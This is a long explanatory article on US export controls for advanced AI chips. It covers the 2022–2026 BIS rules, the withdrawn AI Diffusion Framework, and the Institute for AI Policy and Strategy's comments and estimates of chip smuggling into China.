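# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on US AI chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Framework

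## How US chip export rules work and how IAPS came to comment on them

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that studies how governments can reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its work concerns compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has revised the restrictions several times since. IAPS has published reports, memos and formal comments to the government on the restrictions since 2023. Its researchers have also signed comments in a personal capacity.

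The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. BIS handles "dual-use" items, such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists medical diagnosis and the modelling of nuclear explosions among the uses of AI that runs on such chips.

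### Licences, the control list and public comments

A company that wants to ship a chip abroad starts with the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and lists the technical features that make a product controlled and the destinations that require a licence. ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips above set performance levels, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain even one of them. A commenter asked for an exemption for computers with only one 3A090 chip, but BIS (2023) refused because exporters could then evade the chip control by shipping chips inside larger machines.

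A listed chip can still be exported if BIS grants a licence. According to GAO, officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS, which has 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows exceptional reasons, while case-by-case review has no such default. BIS can therefore open a market by changing the review policy without changing the control list, as it did in January 2026 when it reopened China to one Nvidia chip.

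US controls also apply to chips that never pass through the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made chip if its maker relied on certain US technology, software or equipment, and few advanced chips are made without any of these.

US agencies often propose a rule, collect comments and only then issue a final version. BIS has mostly issued the chip controls as interim final rules, without prior public comment, and these can take effect while the comment period is still open. It does this to prevent stockpiling. BIS argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and hoard parts for supercomputers. For less urgent matters, BIS does propose rules first. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment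 of Reporting Requirements* commented on one such proposal, which would have required developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government.

Anyone can file a comment through a federal website, and BIS publishes it unless the sender marks it as business confidential. The 2022 rule drew 43 relevant comments, which BIS sorted into 78 topics and answered a year later. Some comments led BIS to change the rule. Companies had complained that BIS measured chips in "operations" without defining the word, and BIS agreed and wrote a new formula. It also removed a control on computer technology that it had never intended to impose. BIS restated its national security case in response to broader questions, such as whether the controls would provoke Chinese retaliation.

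An interim final rule is already in force, so a comment on it can influence only the next revision. BIS's replies refer to "a commenter" without naming them, so even when a later rule resembles an IAPS request, the Federal Register seldom shows whose argument persuaded the agency.

### The rule of October 2022 and the chips that slipped under it

BIS began by sending Nvidia and its rival AMD letters in late August 2022 that limited their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). It followed with a general rule on 7 October, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created ECCN 3A090 and required a licence to send chips in that category to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, items for Chinese supercomputers,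 and help from US citizens and companies to advanced chip production in China.

The original 3A090 test had two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The first condition covered connection speed because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection wastes some of their computing power. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing either one. It made the easier change and sold China the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the connection cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was still as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that makes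 up most of AI training.

### The rule of October 2023 and the TPP formula

BIS closed this route in a second interim final rule, which it released on 17 October 2023 and which took effect for the most part a month later. It did not name Nvidia. It wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new version of 3A090 has no connection-speed condition. (One of BIS's replies to commenters in the same document states that it kept the condition, but the text of the entry does not contain it.) What remains is a measure of computing power, Total Processing Performance or TPP:

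TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and the computation in AI models consists largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their datasheets. So 2 × MacTOPS is usually the datasheet figure, which an exporter can multiply by the bit length.

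Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Using 8-bit numbers does not lower the score, because the chip then performs about twice as many operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary, dense figure. The H800 has the same score as the H100. The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the threshold.

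A threshold per chip invites another workaround, which is to buy a larger number of smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each add up to 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced circuitry. Under the 2023 text, 3A090 has two levels:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
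- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip that scores exactly 1,600 falls into the stricter level if its circuitry covers less than about 270 square millimetres, about a third the size of an H100. BIS created an exception for the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b that lets an exporter notify it of a planned sale to China and wait 25 days for an answer. Chips that are not meant for data centres and score below 4,800, including most gaming cards, fall outside 3A090.

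The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China to several dozen countries, partly because BIS worried that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through third countries. BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. Elsewhere it would generally approve applications, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in one of those places. That condition has outlasted later policy changes. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of such companies still need a licence wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

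BIS knowingly left a gap in the rules for remote access to controlled chips. It cited reports that Chinese companies were using these chips in data centres outside China, and it asked cloud providers what further rules might address this. A rule on remote access did not come until November 2026.

### Where IAPS came from

IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit in California. Rethink Priorities' *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (2023), an overview from June of that year, lists compute governance as one of the team's four lines of work. The team became IAPS later in 2023, according to the organisational record in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*. IAPS itself could not have commented on the first chip rule, because comments closed on 31 January 2023, a deadline BIS (2022) had extended from 12 December 2022. The October 2023 rule was the first major chip control to appear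 around the time IAPS was starting up. In its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS described its compute team as currently focused on the effects of existing export controls and possible changes to them.

Two members of that team have worked at BIS, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*. Maxwell Roberts worked on semiconductor export controls and international engagement, and Cassia King was a policy adviser in an office that deals with information and communications technology. Among the longer-standing researchers, Erich Grunewald is a former programmer who has written on chip smuggling, and Onni Aarne specialises in location verification, meaning technical ways to check where a chip is after it is sold.

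Rethink Priorities is still IAPS's legal and financial host, and its board oversees the think tank. IAPS takes money only from philanthropic organisations and individual donors, so it has no commercial stake in how many chips Nvidia sells. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy General Support* records one grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs. IAPS is not a neutral party, though, because its mission from the start has been to reduce potential risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on those risks.

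### The case for treating compute as a strategic resource

Nearly all of IAPS's recommendations on chips rest on the premise that compute resembles oil or steel capacity in the twentieth century, in that it is valuable, scarce, concentrated in few hands, and possible to control. IAPS sets out this premise in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay written after January 2025.

One sign of compute's value is that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have also tended to score higher on tests. IAPS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and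 TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over a few of these firms can therefore affect the whole supply.

I find this the strongest part of the case.

The evidence for scarcity is weaker. IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, adjusted for inflation. But the newer chip also does far more work, and IAPS says in the same essay that hardware has steadily become more cost-effective. CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* offers better evidence, reporting that the chipmaker TSMC is investing near the top of a $52–56 billion range and still warns of tight capacity.

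IAPS compares chip controls to the 1941 US oil embargo against Japan and adds that chip production today is more concentrated than oil production ever was. The comparison has limits, because oil burns once, while a chip that gets past the controls adds to the buyer's capacity for years. Unlike oil, chips can also be used remotely over the internet. IAPS accepts that control is imperfect, and its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* told BIS that "persistent enforcement failures" had weakened the rules.

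The essay answers two objections. One is that better algorithms make compute less important, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost. The record of the past decade supports IAPS's reply that developers spend such savings on larger models and more users, and that training has used more and more compute even as algorithms improved.

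The other objection comes from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to innovate, and that China will have both efficient algorithms and plentiful chips once it can make its own. IAPS answers that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and countries would be taxing chip imports, but the opposite is happening. This refutes the idea that scarcity benefits those who face it, but doesn't settle whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry. BIS acknowledged that possibility in 2023, when it wrote that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening. There is a good case that access to compute matters, but how long the United States can ration it depends on Chinese production and on enforcement.

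### The rules and the IAPS texts

The rules changed direction more than once after 2023. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which expanded the chip controls and added controls on the weights of some AI models, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. Swanson reports in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance for Tech* that BIS abandoned the framework four months later. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The table pairs each rule with the IAPS text closest to it.

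| Date | BIS rule | IAPS text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | None; comments closed before IAPS existed |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds and more countries | Comment of February 2024 |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, withdrawn in May 2025 | Formal comment on the framework |
| 13 January 2026 | Licensing policy for Nvidia H200 sales to China | Memo, *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* |
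| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Policy papers on cloud computing |

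## The AI Diffusion Framework, its withdrawal and what IAPS wanted in its place

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. The framework extended this requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, small orders and approved data centres. According to a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule aimed to keep the technology from moving offshore and have the world's AI run "on American rails". *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, adds that the rule responded more specifically to Chinese buyers evading the existing controls and to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seeking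 large numbers of US chips for their own ambitions.

### Country groups and quotas

The rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 US partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A buyer with both its premises and its headquarters in these places could import chips without a licence once it certified that it would not pass them to anyone outside the group without permission, and would not rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

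BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, Macau, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of them.

The remaining countries, roughly 150 according to Reason, each received a quota. They included India and Brazil, but also Poland and Portugal, which belong to both the EU and NATO. BIS would normally approve licences for such a country until its chips totalled 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. A government that gave the United States assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%. Because the quota was set in computing power, a country that bought faster chips could buy fewer of them.

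Any buyer not linked to China or another embargoed country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. These shipments did not count towards the national quota, which covered only licensed chips.

The table converts the main limits into H100s. Most are round numbers, which suggests that BIS designed the limits with that chip in mind.

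| Limit in the framework | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception: shipment size that required advance notice to BIS | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order exception: yearly maximum per buyer | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Allied buyers: total at which BIS had to receive the certification | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country quota with full increase for assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
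| Company with national authorisation, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Company with national authorisation, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Authorised data centres

Companies that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply to become "validated end users", which would free them from applying for a licence for each purchase. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to such a company would not count against the quota of the country hosting its data centre.

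Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could seek a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A company with this authorisation could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any single country there, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full 25%. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

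Companies from elsewhere, except the embargoed countries and Macau, could apply for a national authorisation, one country at a time. They had to give BIS a list of their customers, and BIS could first seek assurances from the host government. Authorised companies received their own allowance, which grew each quarter until 2027, when one company could own more than six times the chips in its host country's basic quota. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt US standards, and the figures support this. A country that wanted a large AI industry had far more to gain from having companies that met BIS's conditions than from its quota.

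AGORA's copy of the rule sets out those conditions. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS allowed no windows in core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Applicants for a national authorisation had to explain how they would check that chips stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security standards.

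### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted exports of AI models for the first time. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models whose developers do not publish them. Perkins Coie's alert *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 training operations. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would need about two months to perform that many operations, and 1,700 would need almost five years. A buyer could not realistically have trained such a model on one year's small-order allowance, but a country that used its whole quota for one project could have.

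BIS would normally refuse to license these weights for anyone headquartered outside the allied group. Allied companies could store them in other countries, except embargoed ones and Macau, if the data centre met the security standards. They had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for sending questions to the model. Ordinary use of a model over the internet remained unrestricted.

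The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model with published weights, because there is little point in controlling a closed model when anyone can download an equally good one. Still, the amount of training is only a rough guide to danger. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that "a lot of training in and of itself" does not make a model intelligent or risky. Mittelsteadt added that every model then in existence fell below the threshold.

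The control on model weights had a side effect on rented computing. BIS told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered outside the allied group wanted to train a controlled model, since the customer would probably export the result. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that this effectively restricted some cloud services for Chinese companies, and that the framework's withdrawal appeared to remove that restriction.

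### A withdrawal that took eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The press release doesn't estimate the costs to industry. The diplomatic complaint is easier to check, because the framework's list of 18 partners left out much of the EU.

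BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. One warned industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips. Another covered the consequences of letting US chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and the third advised US companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, judged the framework too rigid for allies but expected China to exploit the gaps left by its removal (FDD, 2025).

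The rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, and BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. A Kirkland & Ellis (2025) client alert that month included the heading "Rule Currently in Effect". Companies therefore had to plan around a rule that was still law but that the government had said it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that this left doubt about parts of the framework that codified earlier BIS guidance.

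BIS repealed most of the framework in its remote access rule of November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the framework "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the entry for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survive. One is an exception that lets companies send chips to private manufacturers outside the embargoed countries for development, production and storage. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

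The replacement proved harder to produce. The official agenda for spring 2025 included plans to rescind "portions" of the framework and build a "more streamlined" one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), citing a document seen by Reuters, reported that officials had considered requiring foreign countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 chips or more. The draft would also have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), although an official called the discussions preliminary. The Trump administration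 had thus come close to proposing its own worldwide licence less than a year after it dropped Biden's.

### What IAPS asked for

BIS (2025) had recorded 67 comments on the framework when the docket closed in mid-May 2025, including one that IAPS filed as an organisation. IAPS called the framework "an attempt" to steer the spread of AI through export controls. It assumed that the new administration would replace the framework and offered recommendations for a "strong, streamlined successor".

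IAPS starts from its usual premise that compute is scarce and argues that the existing controls were working. Leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the controls' effect. Only three of the 29 models Epoch AI had identified as trained on the scale of GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese, and the training of Chinese models had grown more slowly than that of American ones since the release of ChatGPT.

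The executives' statements are better evidence than a count of large models. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, so the count cannot show how much of the gap the controls caused.

The broadest of the comment's three aims is to steer where American compute goes around the world so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. The framework used quotas and location limits for the same purpose. IAPS proposes no quotas or percentages of its own in its published summary, so it is unclear from the summary how much computing power IAPS would have let a country like India or the United Arab Emirates import.

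IAPS also wants importing countries, explicitly including allies, to uphold US export controls "or face strict import limits". This goes further than the framework did, which set no quota for the 18 partners and relied on certifications from individual buyers. One practical argument for including allies is that smugglers can work from an allied country as well as from any other, and the local government is better placed than BIS to inspect a warehouse. But import limits on allies would revive the complaint about second-tier status, this time from governments that the framework had spared. In November 2026, BIS adopted a related idea when it threatened licence requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, but the resemblance does not show that IAPS influenced the decision.

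IAPS also wanted BIS to secure important AI models stored abroad. It describes the theft of weights as a potential "compute shortcut", because a thief gets the result of an enormous training run without owning the chips it required. This reasoning holds for training, but the thief would still need a great many chips to offer the model to millions of users, so hardware controls would remain partly effective after a theft.

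IAPS concedes that "overly broad or complex regulations" can stifle legitimate trade and strain cooperation with other countries, but says its comment concentrates on stronger protection. Its main suggestion for easing the conflict is a technical measure, location verification. IAPS argues that this could make enforcement both stricter and simpler, because BIS would need less paperwork if it could check where a chip is.

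### How other submissions differed

IAPS expected the framework to be replaced, while the AI developer Anthropic wanted to keep it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the framework as essential to competition with China and to stopping smuggling, and recommends that the government preserve and strengthen it. Both organizations wanted to limit China's access to compute, but IAPS was ready to start again, which made its advice more useful to an administration that did not intend to keep its predecessor's rule.

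The Cato Institute objected to restricting the spread of AI at all. In its comment, it argued that the worldwide spread of American models is a resource, because developers can gather data on how people use AI only by having users everywhere. John Villasenor of Brookings made a commercial argument, telling Reason that the "byzantine" limits would further reduce demand for American chips. IAPS's concession about broad rules partly addresses these objections but leaves open the main question of whether countries that could not buy American chips would have bought Chinese ones.

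The risk of losing markets to China depends on Chinese supply. IAPS cites reports that TSMC made enough chip components for a million Huawei Ascend 910C processors despite sanctions. IAPS presents this as an enforcement failure, but it also means that Huawei might have had chips to sell to customers who wanted more than their quotas allowed. However, Chinese companies were short of compute and would have competed for those chips. The risk was therefore probably small in 2025 and would have grown with Chinese production, which is a reason to review quotas often. The framework provided for yearly reviews after 2027.

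The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* discusses how export controls could support a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, whereas IAPS's comment aims to protect an American lead. If MIRI is right that developing such systems is dangerous whoever does it, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives the United States time and bargaining power to arrange a pause.

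MIRI also drew attention to progress in algorithms and to the difference between initial training and other uses of compute, both of which are relevant to the 10^26 threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that matter. Like IAPS, MIRI stressed the security of model weights. It also proposed changes to the quotas and to the definition of a controlled model.

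The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offered a narrower design. CNAS (2025) recommended keeping something like a cap for countries that might overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while leaving small orders easy everywhere. This would have met much of the diplomatic objection, since Poland and Portugal were unlikely to overtake the United States. It would have done less against smuggling, which CNAS treated as a separate enforcement problem, because smugglers can operate from countries with no AI ambitions. Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an article on the options after the repeal, likewise favoured keeping some form of country tiers. It also described an alternative policy of individual deals that used chips as a bargaining tool. The 2026 draft, which demanded investment in US data centres, partly resembled that policy.

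### Reporting rules and the AI Action Plan

In 2024, IAPS commented on a proposed BIS rule that would have required AI developers and cluster owners to report to the government on what they were building. BIS planned to collect the reports under its powers to survey American industry. The rule was not an export control and would not have restricted what companies could build or sell.

IAPS made four recommendations in its response. It asked BIS to let individual employees and outside parties submit reports voluntarily. It also wanted BIS to be able to request reports at any time, because a quarterly schedule might miss a sudden breakthrough. It proposed involving a wider range of organisations in developing the reporting standards. Finally, it wanted BIS to set criteria for sharing safety and security information with others who needed it, and perhaps to become a clearing house for it.

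The proposal on employees addresses a weakness of reporting by companies, which have reasons to play down their own problems. Wider sharing is harder to judge, because companies may be less candid if they expect more people to see their reports, and each additional recipient increases the risk of leaks. IAPS recognised the need for clear criteria, but the value of the idea depends on what those criteria would be.

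In March 2025 IAPS advised the White House on its coming AI Action Plan, which the administration published that July. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) centres on building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries, and preparing to adapt as the technology changes. An executive order of 23 July 2025 called for exports of complete packages of American AI technology, and the Commerce Department's trade agency launched the American AI Exports Program in response on 16 March 2026. Fudan University analysts describe the programme and BIS's draft chip rule as distinct but parallel initiatives. The programme launched three days after news of the draft's withdrawal, while companies were still waiting for the rule that was to replace the framework.

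## Smuggled chips: IAPS's estimates and its proposals for enforcement

Controlled chips usually reach China through a buyer in a third country. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, describe a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data centre so that the chips would be in place if Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips were sent to China. Other smugglers have labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

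Nobody in the supply chain has much reason to check where the chips end up. Nvidia sells mostly to companies that build servers, which often sell through several layers of distributors. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so it can be safer for them not to know who the final buyer is. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on foreign buyers in 2021 across all controlled products, and one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Investigating a shell company can take years, but smugglers can set one up in days.

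### The 2023 study and the chip registry

IAPS published an early study of the problem, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), two weeks before BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023. Grunewald and Aird guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips would enter China that year, but they expected the number to grow because the legal limits were fixed while the chips sold elsewhere kept improving. They thought the chips would most likely pass through six Southeast Asian countries (Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines), Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

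The study models two ways of smuggling chips on a large scale. In one, many shell companies place small orders with distributors, which Grunewald and Aird estimated would yield 1,500 chips in 2025. In the other, a few real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending most of the chips to China, which would yield an estimated 14,000. After allowing for their doubts about both, they arrived at an overall estimate of 5,500 chips, with a 95% range from 150 to 200,000. They put the chance of more than 25,000, roughly the number OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, at 20%. These estimates assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would try to smuggle at scale and that the United States would take no new countermeasures.

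Grunewald and Aird were confident about two of their six recommendations, a registry of exported chips and about $50 million more for BIS. They wanted further study of the other four:

- stricter customer checks by exporters
- a licence requirement for key transit countries
- a joint programme of US agencies to secure the supply chain
- checks on buyers by Southeast Asian governments

They judged that all six together would cut the 20% chance to 5% or less.

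For the registry, exporters would give BIS each chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS would then pick chips at random and ask to see them, or have the owners mail them in at short notice. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a formula for the number of inspections:

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

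S is the number of controlled chips abroad, N is the number missing, and p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 out of a million are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance of 229 such chips in a row all being where they should be is about 10%. So 229 inspections, or about 460 a year if BIS repeats the exercise every six months, give a 90% chance of detecting smuggling on that scale. Fist and Grunewald estimate the cost at about $11 million a year.

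The method is cheap, but it depends on honest records. Grunewald and Aird concede that exporters might leave chips off the list, and they rely on the inspections to discourage this. They defend the registry against the objection that it means too much central monitoring by arguing that nearly all the owners are companies and that the US nuclear regulator already tracks some radioactive devices in a similar way.

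### The comment of February 2024

CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR*, dated 21 February 2024, proposed the registry to BIS in response to the October 2023 rule. Fist and Grunewald almost certainly wrote it, since it cites their joint paper as the authors' own work. The comment gives "the views of the authors alone and not those of their employers", so it is not a formal IAPS position, unlike the later comment on the diffusion framework, which also called for location verification.

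The comment asked BIS for an explicit strategy covering chipmaking equipment, chips, supercomputers, rented computing and AI models. BIS had listed aims ranging from limiting Chinese military logistics to preventing the design of weapons of mass destruction, which call for very different levels of enforcement. A developer needs thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips to train a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost, but only tens or hundreds to train a specialised model that predicts protein sequences or steers a robot. Random inspections are much better suited to detecting smuggling on the larger scale. By the formula above, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections to have the same chance of noticing that 100 chips in a million were missing.

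The comment also proposed new country groups that reflect the risk of diversion. This makes sense because a country can have good relations with the United States and still be an easy place to set up a shell company.

BIS had asked how to define a "data center" chip, because its rule treats such chips more strictly than gaming cards. The comment called the problem "to some extent intractable". Developers can train specialised models fairly cheaply on gaming cards, so a rule based on a chip's intended market will always leave some useful AI hardware uncontrolled.

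### How many chips got through in 2024

By 2025 there was far more evidence of smuggling. Six news outlets had reported it happening on a large scale, and Singapore had arrested three people over $390 million worth of servers. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, though they warn that some were probably fake. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS released the paper in collaboration with IAPS, but the views in it are its authors' own.

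The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. Most of the total comes from small resellers. The number of sellers ranges from 38 to 150, based on a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 sellers, 25 of which the reporters verified. Average sales range from 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller per month, give roughly 118,000 chips a year.

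Sales per seller account for most of the uncertainty, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. They are also the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. With 70 sellers, that would mean only 14,000 chips. They included higher figures because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and might have missed larger operations. That is reasonable, but the median depends heavily on how common such orders were.

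Grunewald and Fist also model cloud companies acting as fronts, but they put only a 20% chance on this route having been used. If it was, they assume that one to ten companies each bought between 10,000 and 100,000 chips and diverted 40% to 99% of them. This mostly raises the upper end of the estimate. They also allow a 5% chance that their whole approach is wrong. They admit that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties. Even so, they write at one point that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is firmer than their model's finding that this was more likely than not.

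A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), supports the general scale. It combines a similar model of Chinese resellers with a separate count of chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way. The reseller model borrows inputs from Grunewald and Fist, so only the count is independent evidence. The count comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Neither case had been proven when Epoch AI published its estimate.

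| Source | Year of smuggling | Central estimate (chips) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast | 2025 | 5,500 | 150–200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

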